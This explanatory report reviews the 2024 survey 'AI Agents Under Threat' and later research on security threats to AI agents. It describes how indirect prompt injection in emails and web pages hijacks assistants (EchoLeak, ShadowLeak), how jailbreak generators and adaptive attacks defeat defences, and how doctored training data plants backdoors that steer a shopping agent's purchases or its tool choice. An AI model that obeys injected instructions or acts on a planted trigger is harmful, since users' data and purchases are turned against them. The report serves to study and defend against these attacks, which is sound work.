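# "AI Agents Under Threat": the 2024 survey of security challenges facing AI agents

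## What the survey covers and how it sorts threats

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. A language model is software trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own it can only write, but once a developer connects it to tools, a trick that would have made it produce a bad paragraph can make it send a private document to a stranger or delete a folder. *AI Agents Under Threat* (2025), by Deng, Guo and colleagues, is an early attempt to organise the research on such attacks.

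Zehang Deng, Yongjian Guo, Changzhou Han, Wanlun Ma, Junwu Xiong, Sheng Wen and Yang Xiang posted the survey on the preprint server arXiv in June 2024 and revised it that September. *ACM Computing Surveys*, a journal of review articles, published the 36-page survey online in February 2025 and in its July 2025 issue. The authors report collecting more than 100 papers dated January 2022 to April 2024, drawn from leading AI and security conferences and from highly cited preprints. The journal version cites work from late 2024, so its text differs from the preprint's. This report uses the wording and ratings of the September 2024 preprint.

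### One round of an email assistant

Suppose Ana, who runs a bakery, asks her email assistant to find the March invoice from her flour supplier and forward it to her accountant. The program first assembles a prompt, the block of text that goes into the model. Deng and colleagues divide the prompt into three parts: the instruction, where the developers describe the assistant's job and rules; external context, which is material the program fetches, such as earlier emails; and the user input, here Ana's one-sentence request. The model receives all three as a single run of text. The survey calls this intake perception.

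The model then breaks the request into smaller jobs, puts them in order and picks a tool for the current one. This part is called the brain. Ana's assistant has to search the mailbox before it can forward anything, so the model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and supplies the values it needs. Here the call names the mailbox search and supplies the supplier's name and the month. The model has no direct access to the mailbox. Ordinary software reads the call, runs the search and returns the result, known as an observation.

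The assistant adds the observation to the prompt, and the model processes the whole prompt again to choose the next step. The assistant then forwards the invoice with another tool call, receives an observation confirming that the message was sent, and tells Ana it has finished. The tool calls and whatever happens inside the tools make up the action part of the agent.

During the task, the assistant also keeps working notes in short-term memory, which can hold only as much text as the model can take in at once. Afterwards it may save something for next time, such as the accountant's address, in long-term memory. This is usually a vector database, which turns each entry into a list of numbers so that entries with similar meanings get similar lists. When Ana makes a new request, the database turns that into numbers too and returns the closest entries. Closeness is often measured by cosine similarity,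 which is the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) instead divides each round of an agent's work into eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection, in which the agent checks its own output. Simple agents skip planning and reflection, and most agents repeat selection, execution and observation many times within one plan. In larger systems, one model may plan while another carries out the steps.

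Ana wrote one sentence of the text the model read to do this job. The developers wrote some of the rest, and strangers who send email to Ana wrote most of it. In ordinary software, a programmer largely fixes the order of operations in advance. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* that an agent can choose its steps as it goes, based on the task and the text in front of it, so anyone who can get text in front of the model has some chance of influencing those steps.

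### Four gaps and six places

Deng and colleagues trace agents' insecurity to four "knowledge gaps" and sort the known threats into six places. The gaps correspond to the places as follows, with Ana's assistant as the example.

| Knowledge gap | Place | In the email assistant | Threats reviewed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable multi-step user inputs | Perception | The prompt | Prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, jailbreaks |
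| Complex internal execution | Brain | The model's choice of steps | Backdoors, misalignment, hallucination, faulty plans |
| Complex internal execution | Action | The search and forward tools | Excessive permissions, leaks between agent and tool, compromised tools |
| Variable operating environments | Environment | The machines and accounts it runs on | Weak isolation, exhausted computing resources, attacks on sensors and devices |
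| Untrusted outside parties | Other agents | The accountant's own assistant, if it replies | Secret collusion, spreading errors, deception between rivals |
| Untrusted outside parties | Memory | Saved addresses and notes | Poisoned entries, privacy leaks, bad retrieval |

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its proper ones. It is indirect when the attacker plants the text in something the agent retrieves. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own safety rules. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only when a chosen trigger is present. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model produces. The survey uses "misalignment" to mean any mismatch between what people intend and what the agent does.

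The survey uses the word "threat" broadly. It includes faulty plans, which have no attacker behind them and which it attributes entirely to the model's own lack of robustness. It also includes the limited size of short-term memory and the risk that people grow emotionally attached to simulated characters. This breadth is defensible because Ana's invoice ends up in the wrong inbox whether a criminal or a model's bad guess put it there, but it is awkward for a security engineer who wants to know what an adversary can cause on purpose. Kim and colleagues also include model mistakes in their scheme, but they tie them to an adversary. For example, models that write code tend to invent the names of software packages, and an attacker can register a malicious package under a name that models often invent.

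### The summary table and its ratings

The survey summarises the papers it reviews in one large table. Each row covers one paper and lists its year, where the threat arises, who or what causes it, its effect, and how good the available defences are. The row for *PoisonedRAG*, a 2024 paper on planting false documents in the store an agent consults, lists memory as the place, a malicious user as the cause, manipulated output or malicious behaviour as the effect, and the defences as none or weak.

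The column for causes distinguishes malicious users from the way an agent is deployed, which could have separated attacks from accidents, but the survey doesn't apply this distinction consistently. It lists "malicious user" as the cause for *Memory Matters*, a 2023 paper on the need for better long-term memory, although the survey's discussion cites that paper for poor retrieval from badly organised memories, with no attacker involved.

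Defences get one of three ratings: no or weak defence, medium, or strong. Neither the legend nor the discussion of individual threats gives criteria for choosing between them, and the lowest rating covers both weak defences and the absence of any. For example, the text lists prompt engineering, misinformation detection and majority voting as common countermeasures to the spread of misinformation among cooperating agents, but the paper cited on the subject gets the lowest rating in the table. Presumably the researchers think these countermeasures are weak, but a reader who saw only the table could as easily conclude that none exist. The ratings are best read as seven researchers' judgement, in 2024, of where work was missing.

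"AI Agents Under Threat" draws seven research directions from its review: better inspection of inputs, bias and fairness, strict auditing of tool use, sound baselines for safety evaluation, policies for developing and deploying agents, safer architectures for interaction, and robust memory management.

Papers throughout this literature report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated aim, but the aim varies. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) found the term used for producing forbidden text, choosing a malicious tool, disclosing information, completing a harmful task, manipulating another agent and changing an outside system. They propose three levels of success. Suppose a hostile email tells Ana's assistant to send all her invoices to an outsider. A change in the model's reply is model compromise,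 a plan to forward the invoices is agent compromise, and the invoices leaving the mailbox is system impact. An attack could succeed 90% of the time at the first level and almost never at the last, so success rates from different papers are comparable only if they measure the same event.

### Attacks that fall in two places

Several attacks appear in more than one of the survey's six categories. Deng and colleagues discuss instructions hidden in web pages under perception, because the text ends up in the prompt, and again under action, because a browsing tool brought it in. They cite the same paper both times and cross-reference the passages. *Agent Smith*, a study of a jailbreak that passes from agent to agent, appears under perception in the text and under other agents in the table. Morris II, a self-copying malicious prompt, appears under both other agents and memory, and the survey also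 cites it among prompt injection papers under perception. The table lists that reference under memory, but with the name "wunderwuzzi", although Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi wrote the Morris II paper.

The mislabelled row is a slip, but the double filing has a deeper cause. The six places mix points where hostile material enters with points where it takes effect. Perception, other agents and memory can all be entry points, while brain and action are mostly where the material takes effect. The hostile email in Ana's mailbox, for example, arrives as the observation from a search (action), joins the prompt (perception), changes the plan (brain) and makes the assistant send the invoices out through the forwarding tool (action again). If the assistant also saves the outsider's address as a trusted contact, the attack has reached memory and may resurface next month.

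This matters most when someone tries to fix a flaw. Kim and colleagues examined five publicly catalogued flaws in AutoGPT, an open-source agent. In one, instructions on a web page could lead the model to call a code-running tool with a file path outside the agent's permitted folder. The tool would then overwrite AutoGPT's own source files, and the altered program would run at the next restart. Later versions filter out such paths but don't address the model's readiness to follow the web page's instructions. The same flaw would therefore look fixed under "action" and unfixed under "perception". Kim and colleagues found that in all five cases the patches dealt with the consequences but not the upstream causes.

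### How later surveys sort the field

Later authors mostly treat the survey as a good account of threats that covers other matters less fully. Shahriar and colleagues, whose revised survey covers 274 papers, rate it as covering threats fully, defences partly, and benchmarks and security applications of agents not at all. The benchmark rating is slightly harsh, since Deng and colleagues discuss existing test suites in a research direction on safety evaluation. Kim and colleagues call it one of the two surveys closest to their own, but object that both limit their defences largely to techniques applied to the model. This objection seems fair, since most of the remedies in Deng and colleagues involve training the model, prompting it differently or adding a detector, although they also describe testing tool use in a sandbox and restricting plans with a formal grammar.

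Each later survey sorts threats differently. Kim and colleagues start with the attacker's access. An external adversary can only alter material the agent may pick up, a user-level adversary can write into its input, and an internal adversary can reach the model or the memory. They add seven design choices, including how far the agent trusts outside data and who determines its workflow, and argue that more flexibility in each tends to increase the risk. A developer can use this analysis before any attack occurs. For example, if Ana's assistant never needs to write to new addresses, removing that ability limits the damage from a family of attacks, including ones not yet invented.

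Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, sort threats mainly by kind of attack, using five categories: prompt injection and jailbreaks, autonomous cyber-exploitation and tool abuse, multi-agent and protocol-level threats, interface and environment risks, and governance and autonomy concerns. They say that the categories can overlap and that they file each attack under its main distinguishing property.

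Researchers also disagree about what such a survey should include. Deng and colleagues include a good deal of research on models that had no tools. On backdoors, for instance, they reason from earlier results on language models and call it "plausible to assert" that agents built on them are vulnerable too. Kim and colleagues exclude work on standalone models, and Baek and colleagues include it only where the attack exploits or affects something specific to agents. Figures from Shahriar and colleagues give some support to including this work. About half of the attacks they reviewed are native to agents, while roughly two in five either carry over from the underlying model unchanged or grow worse once the model has tools and memory. A survey that left out the model literature would therefore miss a large share of the attacks that affect agents. However, an attack's success rate on a chatbot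 can't be assumed to hold for an agent.

The most direct challenge to the six places comes from Baek and colleagues, who published in September 2026 after reviewing 66 studies. They argue that sorting along any single dimension hides the path an attack takes, because an attack can enter across one boundary, corrupt something elsewhere and do its damage in a third spot. They describe each threat with four labels:

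T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

S is the part of the system affected, B is the boundary the hostile material crosses, P is the security property that fails, and A is the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested the threat. Each can have several values. For the hostile email, S would be reasoning and planning as well as action and tools, B would be the boundary between agent and tool, P would include the integrity of the agent's goal and the confidentiality of the invoices, and A would be a single agent.

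Two of the survey's examples show why it helps to record P, the security property an attack violates. In one study, an attacker intercepts messages between agents and makes them change their answers to test questions. In another, one agent extracts personal data from a second. Both attacks cross the boundary between agents, so a scheme with a single category for "other agents" would group them together. Recording P distinguishes the first, a failure of integrity, from the second, a failure of confidentiality, which calls for different defences.

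The four labels still do not show the path of an attack, because the notation, as Baek and colleagues state, encodes neither the order of events nor their causes. An email that corrupts memory and later triggers a tool call would get the same notation as one that triggers the tool call and then corrupts memory. The order and causes have to be explained in prose, as Deng and colleagues do.

The A label shows how unevenly researchers have tested these threats, which the older scheme had no category for. Of 22 attack studies that released code, data or other material for inspection, 16 used a single agent, as did 10 of 11 benchmarks. These counts overlap because ten of the benchmarks belong to studies in the same group, and both counts describe only the selected work. But Shahriar and colleagues, with a much larger collection, also found that the field works mainly on single agents. Ling (2026),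 in *Toward Secure LLM Agents*, reports that benchmarks also underrepresent risks that build up over long tasks and stored state. A six-place scheme gives "other agents" the same standing as "perception", although considerably fewer experiments have examined it.

Still, the simpler scheme has advantages. Its places are mostly parts of a system that somebody maintains, so the person responsible for the assistant's memory knows which pages to read. A newcomer can learn it in a few minutes, which is hardly true of 32 threat families with four sets of labels each, and Baek and colleagues themselves arrange those families in three broad groups to keep them readable. They cite Deng and colleagues as a source for more than a dozen of the families, so the material carried over to the new scheme. Overlap is tolerable too, if a survey admits it, as Chhabra and colleagues do, and cross-refers, as Deng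 and colleagues do for web pages. But the six places are a poor basis for counting threats or comparing defence marks, because both assume that an attack belongs to one place, and the attack on Ana's mailbox passed through four.

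## Malicious instructions in prompts and retrieved text

The hostile email in Ana's mailbox works because her assistant's model can't reliably distinguish a stranger's text from a request by Ana. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) called this attack indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic account of it in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that an outsider could plant a malicious prompt in a web page or an email and wait for somebody else's assistant to retrieve it. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the user typed the malicious prompt.

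Among other targets, Greshake and colleagues attacked Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that ran in a browser sidebar and could read whatever page the user had open. Text on the page that was invisible to human visitors could change what the chatbot did. The attack took little skill, because an attacker could write in ordinary language and often only had to state a goal for the model to work out the details. They compared feeding retrieved text to such a model with running a stranger's program on your own computer.

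### Why a model takes data for an order

The software that assembles Ana's prompt can track the source of each of the three parts because it put them there. Most chat models also receive special markers between the parts. But these markers are symbols in the same sequence as the text, and their effect on the model depends only on its training.

Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and careless programs passed them to the database, which ran them. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Nobody has found an equally clean way to separate instructions from data inside a language model. Ana's request and her supplier's email are both plain English, and the model puts both through the same computation.

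An attack also can't be identified from its wording alone, because what matters is who wrote the instruction. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account. This is a normal request if it comes from Ana, but it may be an attack if it appears in a document she asked the assistant to summarise. It may also be harmless, since emails often contain instructions meant for human readers, which an assistant may carry out by mistake.

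### Injections and jailbreaks

Deng and colleagues distinguish two main forms of direct injection, in which the attacker types the malicious text. Goal hijacking replaces the developers' task with the attacker's, as when a customer gets a shop's chatbot to do something unrelated to the shop. Prompt leaking gets the model to reveal its hidden instructions, which may contain business secrets or passwords. Both usually harm the developer, whereas indirect injection more often harms the user.

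The survey describes the conversion of Bing Chat into a phishing tool as direct injection by "malicious developers", but it cites Greshake and colleagues, whose attacker was an outsider planting text for the chatbot to retrieve. The survey's summary table correctly lists the attacker as a malicious data provider.

Deng and colleagues separate jailbreaks from injection by cause. They say injection succeeds because an agent can't distinguish user input from system instructions, while a jailbreak succeeds because the model is inherently prone to being misled by its user. This distinction is hard to draw in practice, particularly as they also describe direct injection as a way around developers' moderation policies. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a more useful test, based on who the attacker is and what the agent should do. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the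 request is harmful, so the agent can refuse. Under indirect injection, Ana's request is legitimate. If the assistant refuses, the attacker fails, but Ana's accountant doesn't get the invoice, so the assistant has to ignore the injected sentence in the email and still use the rest.

The survey's main examples of automated jailbreaks date from 2023. One is PAIR, introduced by Chao, Robey and colleagues in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). One model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge decides whether the answer breaks the rules. If it doesn't, the attacking model gets the whole exchange back and tries again. The survey expands the acronym as "Probabilistic Automated Instruction Recognition", although PAIR doesn't recognise instructions. The original paper expands it as "Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement".

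*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) borrows from fuzzing, which finds bugs by feeding a program many variations of an input. GPTFuzzer starts with human-written jailbreak templates, alters them, and keeps the versions that work.

PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-4 and 73% to Gemini-Pro, but only 4% to Llama-2 and none to Claude-2. Yu and colleagues reported success rates of over 90% on Llama-2 and 90% on Claude-2. The studies used different questions and judges, so the gap is a good reason not to treat any of these figures as a property of the model. Nobody would now choose to build an agent on these chatbots either. The loop of trying, scoring and revising is still useful, and researchers now use versions of it to test defences against injection.

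### The defences the survey recommends

One recommendation is to train models to rank instructions by source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) put developers' messages at the top, users' messages below them, and text returned by tools, including web pages, at the bottom. Their training examples teach a model to follow a lower-ranked instruction when it fits the higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if the instruction were absent when it conflicts with them.

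Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's resistance to attacks improved by up to 63%, and it also improved against kinds of attack they had left out of training, including jailbreaks. However, the model sometimes refused harmless requests that looked like attacks. They also trained it to ignore every instruction in web results and tool output, which is safe but also blocks instructions the user wants followed. If Ana says "do what the flour supplier asks in the latest email", the model would ignore the supplier's request because the email is in the lowest-ranked part of the prompt.

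They correctly expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. Two years after the idea of ranking instructions appeared, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes injection as a documented problem in nearly every setting where companies deploy language models.

Another recommendation is to mark external data so that the model can recognise it. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested three ways to do this, each with a warning in the instructions not to obey the marked text. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document, and datamarking puts one between all its words. Encoding rewrites the document in a scheme such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits that a capable model can decode.

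Delimiters cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo by about half. Datamarking cut it from around 50% to 3.1% for summarising a document and to 8% for answering questions about one. Encoding cut it the most, to 0% and 1.8% respectively, but GPT-3.5 Turbo made so many decoding mistakes that Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for stronger models such as GPT-4.

These numbers are impressive, but the test was very easy. Each of the 1,000 hostile documents used a variation of the same attack, telling the model to forget its instructions and reply with one keyword, and no tools were involved. This measures model compromise, the lowest level on the three-level scale of Baek and colleagues. The test also offers little evidence about an attacker who knows the documents are marked. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a later paper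 by Google researchers, marking works mainly by breaking up the attack's trigger words, so that the model is less likely to process them as instructions. If so, the model hasn't really learned where the text came from.

Deng and colleagues also recommend detectors and reminders. A detector is usually a second model that checks the first model's inputs or outputs and blocks what looks suspicious. A reminder repeats the user's original request to the model, so that instructions in a stranger's email are less likely to divert it from the task.

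"AI Agents Under Threat" notes that research had mostly covered "straightforward scenarios" and that the defences might not hold up in complex real systems. It therefore calls for faster and more accurate inspection of inputs. It cites a tool called Maatphor, "limited by a success rate of only 60%", as an example of the shortfall.

The 60% figure measures the strength of attacks, and the survey misreads it. Salem, Paverd and Köpf (2023), in *Maatphor*, built a tool that generates new versions of a known injection, so that defenders can check whether a fix stops more than the original wording. The tool doesn't inspect inputs. Starting from a prompt that never worked, it consistently produced versions that worked at least 60% of the time within 40 rounds. Each version was tried five times, so this means at least three successes out of five. A higher figure would have shown that Maatphor was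 better at generating attacks and that the system under test was more vulnerable to them. The figure therefore doesn't support the survey's call for better inspection, though that call may well be right.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak confidential data. The victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When they later asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email, hidden instructions in the message made Copilot put sensitive material into the web address of an image in its reply. The victim's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

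*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past a detector for injected prompts, a filter on outside links and a list of approved sites. The last two were conventional web security measures, and each had a gap. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published it in June, and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

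Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, though the theft was a realistic demonstration and the same product had a similar flaw earlier. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes that flaw, which a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. It also allowed an email to make Copilot search the victim's inbox and hide the results in a link, but unlike EchoLeak, it required the victim to click the link.

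OpenAI's ChatGPT had a flaw related to Microsoft's. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) covers this flaw, called ShadowLeak, which affected the Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company watching its own computers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

### Attackers who adapt

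Reddy and Gujral suggested several remedies for EchoLeak, including tagging external text and telling the model not to obey it. A month later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported the results of attacks on twelve defences, including one of this type.

Several of their tests used AgentDojo, now the usual public test bed for measuring injection. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 tasks and 629 security tests. An agent works with simulated email, bank accounts, travel bookings or team chat, and the hostile text is placed where a real attacker could put it, such as in the body of an email. Ordinary software then checks whether the money moved or the message went out, which is a much better test than looking for a keyword in a reply.

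Most developers of the twelve defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues raised the rate above 90% against most of the defences by letting the attacker adapt to each one. Against spotlighting, the family of methods that Hines and colleagues proposed, the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded about 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks over 95%. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, which is similar to the reminders described in the survey, did no better. Three of the four detectors missed more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth missed 71%. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, from 2% to 96%. In an attack competition with more than 500 participants, people collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

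Some defences may still help, despite these results. Nasr and colleagues describe the spotlighting they tested as a use of delimiters, the version Hines and colleagues had advised against, so datamarking and encoding may be somewhat stronger. The attackers also had generous conditions. For example, the automated attack on the detectors had access to the detector's suspicion score for each attempt. Someone emailing Ana wouldn't have those scores, although they could subscribe to the same assistant and practise on it. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attacks.

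The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks persists in newer models. *PISmith* (2026) reports a success rate of 0.95 for its adaptive attack against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model with built-in defences against injection. Every fixed attack had failed on that model, so testing only fixed attacks would have missed the vulnerability.

### More training examples, weaker agents?

PISmith is a tool that learns to write injections, and developers can train an agent on the attacks it finds. Training on more successful attacks may not make an agent safer. Zorz (November 2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents trained on the larger of two collections of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests.

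The finding comes from He and colleagues, who compared PISmith with another tool, RL-Hammer. They ran both against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the same 560 practice tasks. They then trained each model on each resulting collection, once with supervised training and once with reinforcement learning. Supervised training has the model copy correct behaviour, while reinforcement learning rewards it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They attacked the trained agents on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three methods not used in training. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by the most successful method.

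| Model and training | Collection sizes (RL-Hammer, PISmith) | Hijacked after RL-Hammer training | Hijacked after PISmith training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 and 7,132 | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 4,282 and 7,132 | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 and 1,783 | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 1,671 and 1,783 | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

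The news doesn't show that training on injections makes agents worse. Both columns are for trained agents, and Zorz notes that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on all of them against an untrained Qwen3-4B. There is also little evidence that a larger collection does harm. Only the first row has a big difference. The others differ by one or two tasks, and on Llama the larger collection had only 112 more examples.

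The experiment does support the weaker claim that training on many attacks doesn't guarantee a resistant agent. He and his colleagues think the tools find a trick that works and then repeat it in new words. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers found that the tool could satisfy them by changing capitalization. An agent trained on thousands of copies of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

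The PIPETTE system sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attacking model for finding a new one. Adaptive attacks succeeded against agents trained this way on between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. The agents also stayed useful. After PIPETTE training, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of normal AgentDojo tasks, slightly more than before. Ordinary supervised training, by contrast, had cut the share that Llama-3.1-8B completed from 40% to about 16%, perhaps because the agent learned to give up whenever a document contained anything like an order.

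The adaptive attackers had around 250 attempts per task, and the people who designed the defence also ran the test. Given what happened to the twelve defences when other researchers attacked them, 10% is probably a lower bound.

### Keeping the plan away from the data

In all these defences, the same model processes the stranger's text and decides what to do next. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, splits these jobs between two models. (It is unrelated to CAMEL, a system of conversing agents that Deng and colleagues discuss.) One model receives only Ana's request and writes the plan, which is to find the March invoice, look up the accountant's address and forward the invoice there. The other model, which has no tools, extracts information from the emails. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and can block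 a step that would send private data to an address taken from a stranger's email.

A sentence in an email can't add a step to this plan, because the planning model never receives it. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, which models repeatedly fail to do. The survey recommends a similar approach, explicit constraints on how agents interact with outside resources, but most of the specific techniques it lists try to improve the model's judgement.

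CaMeL doesn't check whether an email is true, so a fake invoice could still reach the accountant if the second model picks it out as the real one. The design also suits some tasks better than others. Ana can ask for an invoice, but "sort out whatever the supplier wants" is difficult to plan before reading the supplier's message. The tradeoff seems good on AgentDojo, where *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as substantially more secure than spotlighting or repeating the user's request, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. Nasr and colleagues did not include CaMeL among their twelve targets. Five of those researchers had worked on it, so a determined attack by somebody else would be worth seeing.

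CaMeL also assumes that the request comes from the user. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that this assumption can fail too, in Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the assistant started any of nine built-in tasks when it registered a click, without checking that a person had clicked. Another extension in the same browser could fake the click and make Claude go through the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had allowed Claude to act without asking.

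The attacker supplied no text, so this isn't prompt injection, although Constantin presents it as one of four July attacks with the same underlying flaw. Ranking instructions or marking data would have made no difference, because the forged command arrived with the user's authority. The extension can fix this by checking that the click is real.

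## Backdoors, faulty plans and unsafe tool use inside one agent

An attacker plants a backdoor before Ana installs her assistant, by tampering with the examples its model learns from. A certain word or situation then triggers behaviour that Ana never asked for. Injecting a prompt or faking a click, by contrast, requires the attacker to reach the assistant while it is running.

Deng and colleagues discuss backdoors, faulty plans and unsafe tool use under their second knowledge gap, complex internal execution. They group these threats because users can't observe most of what an agent does between the request and the answer, so problems there can go unnoticed for a long time.

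### A shopping agent with a favourite brand

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, tested what a backdoor can do once a model works in steps. Call the user's request q, the agent's thought and action at step i sᵢ, and the observation that comes back oᵢ. The model's chance of producing a particular run of N steps, given those observations, is

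π(s₁ | q) × π(s₂ | q, s₁, o₁) × … × π(s_N | q, s₁, o₁, …, s_N₋₁, o_N₋₁)

where π is the probability the model gives to a step after everything before it. The attacker trains the model on doctored runs to make the bad steps likely. A simple chatbot has only one factor to tamper with, its answer. In an agent the attacker can tamper with any of them, and can leave the last one alone.

Yang and colleagues tried three versions. In the first two, the agent shopped in a simulated online store and the attacker wanted it to buy Adidas. In one, the word "sneakers" in the user's request triggered the agent to add "Adidas" to its first search. In the other, the agent searched normally, and the trigger was Adidas shoes appearing among the results. The researchers used GPT-4 to write the doctored runs and mixed them into a training set of 1,866 clean ones, 351 of them about shopping. They trained Llama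 2 7B, a small open model, on the mixture and then gave it 100 requests for sneakers.

| Doctored runs in training | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, trigger in the request | 37% | 51% | 73% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Attack success, trigger in the search results | 17% | 48% | 49% | 50% | 78% | 78% |

The clean model already behaved as the attacker wanted in 9% of the second set of tests, so the bottom row slightly overstates the attack's effect. With 50 doctored runs, the agent completed about nine in ten sneaker requests, slightly more than the clean model. But the score for how well the purchase fitted the request fell from 65 to 48 in the first version and from 64 to 40 in the second.

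In the third version, which Yang and colleagues call a Thought-Attack, the final answer stays correct. They trained an agent to use one translation tool whenever it had to translate something, although two others would have done the job. The agent translated about as well as before, but a single call could let whoever runs the favoured tool read the text. At the strongest setting, every translation example in the training data used this tool. An honest developer could produce the same data by accident, so it's hard to say what a detector should look for.

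Yang and colleagues tried to detect the backdoors by adapting a method that flags unusual patterns in the model's internal activity. They set it to raise false alarms on 5% of clean runs. It missed between 83% and 96% of the runs with the trigger in the request and every run with the trigger in the search results. Specifying which step to inspect barely helped, and a real defender wouldn't have that information.

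Deng and colleagues conclude that defences against backdoors protect the model but not the whole agent. If anything, this overstates the protection, because the three defences they cite as examples come from research on image recognition. A newer framework, *BackdoorAgent* (2026), supports their concern. It uses "backdoor" more broadly, to include triggers that an attacker plants in an agent's plans, memory or tools without retraining the model. Cleaning the model would not remove these triggers, which persisted in 44% of attacks on planning and 78% of attacks on memory when the agent used a GPT model.

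### 250 documents

Forty doctored runs made up about 2% of the data in the shopping experiment. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. This weakens the objection that an attacker is unlikely to control 2% of what a large company trains on. The work came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

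The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish, to make the trained model produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

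Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. This result is the most relevant to Yang and colleagues' experiment because it suggests that a few dozen doctored runs might still work in a much larger collection.

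The evidence is only suggestive, though, because producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than quietly steering a purchase. Souly and colleagues left open whether complicated behaviour in agents needs more poisoned data. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives realistic safety training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. And 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading models. The finding removes a reason for thinking large models are safe, but it doesn't show that the attack would work on a commercial assistant.

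### Plans that fail without an attacker

Suppose Ana's assistant misreads the dates in her mailbox and picks last March's invoice. It forwards that invoice to her accountant, who pays it a second time, and then files the real invoice as a duplicate. Each step after the misreading was reasonable given the one before.

Deng and colleagues cite *Testing and Understanding Erroneous Planning in LLM Agents through Synthesized User Inputs* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2024) for the idea that an agent's chain of steps can act as an "error amplifier". Ji, Wu and colleagues offer the phrase as an intuition and don't measure the effect. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, and the agent never recovers from a mistake, the whole run succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). This calculation shows errors accumulating, but amplification would also require a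 small early mistake to cause a bigger one later. An agent that checks its observations might just as well catch the early mistake.

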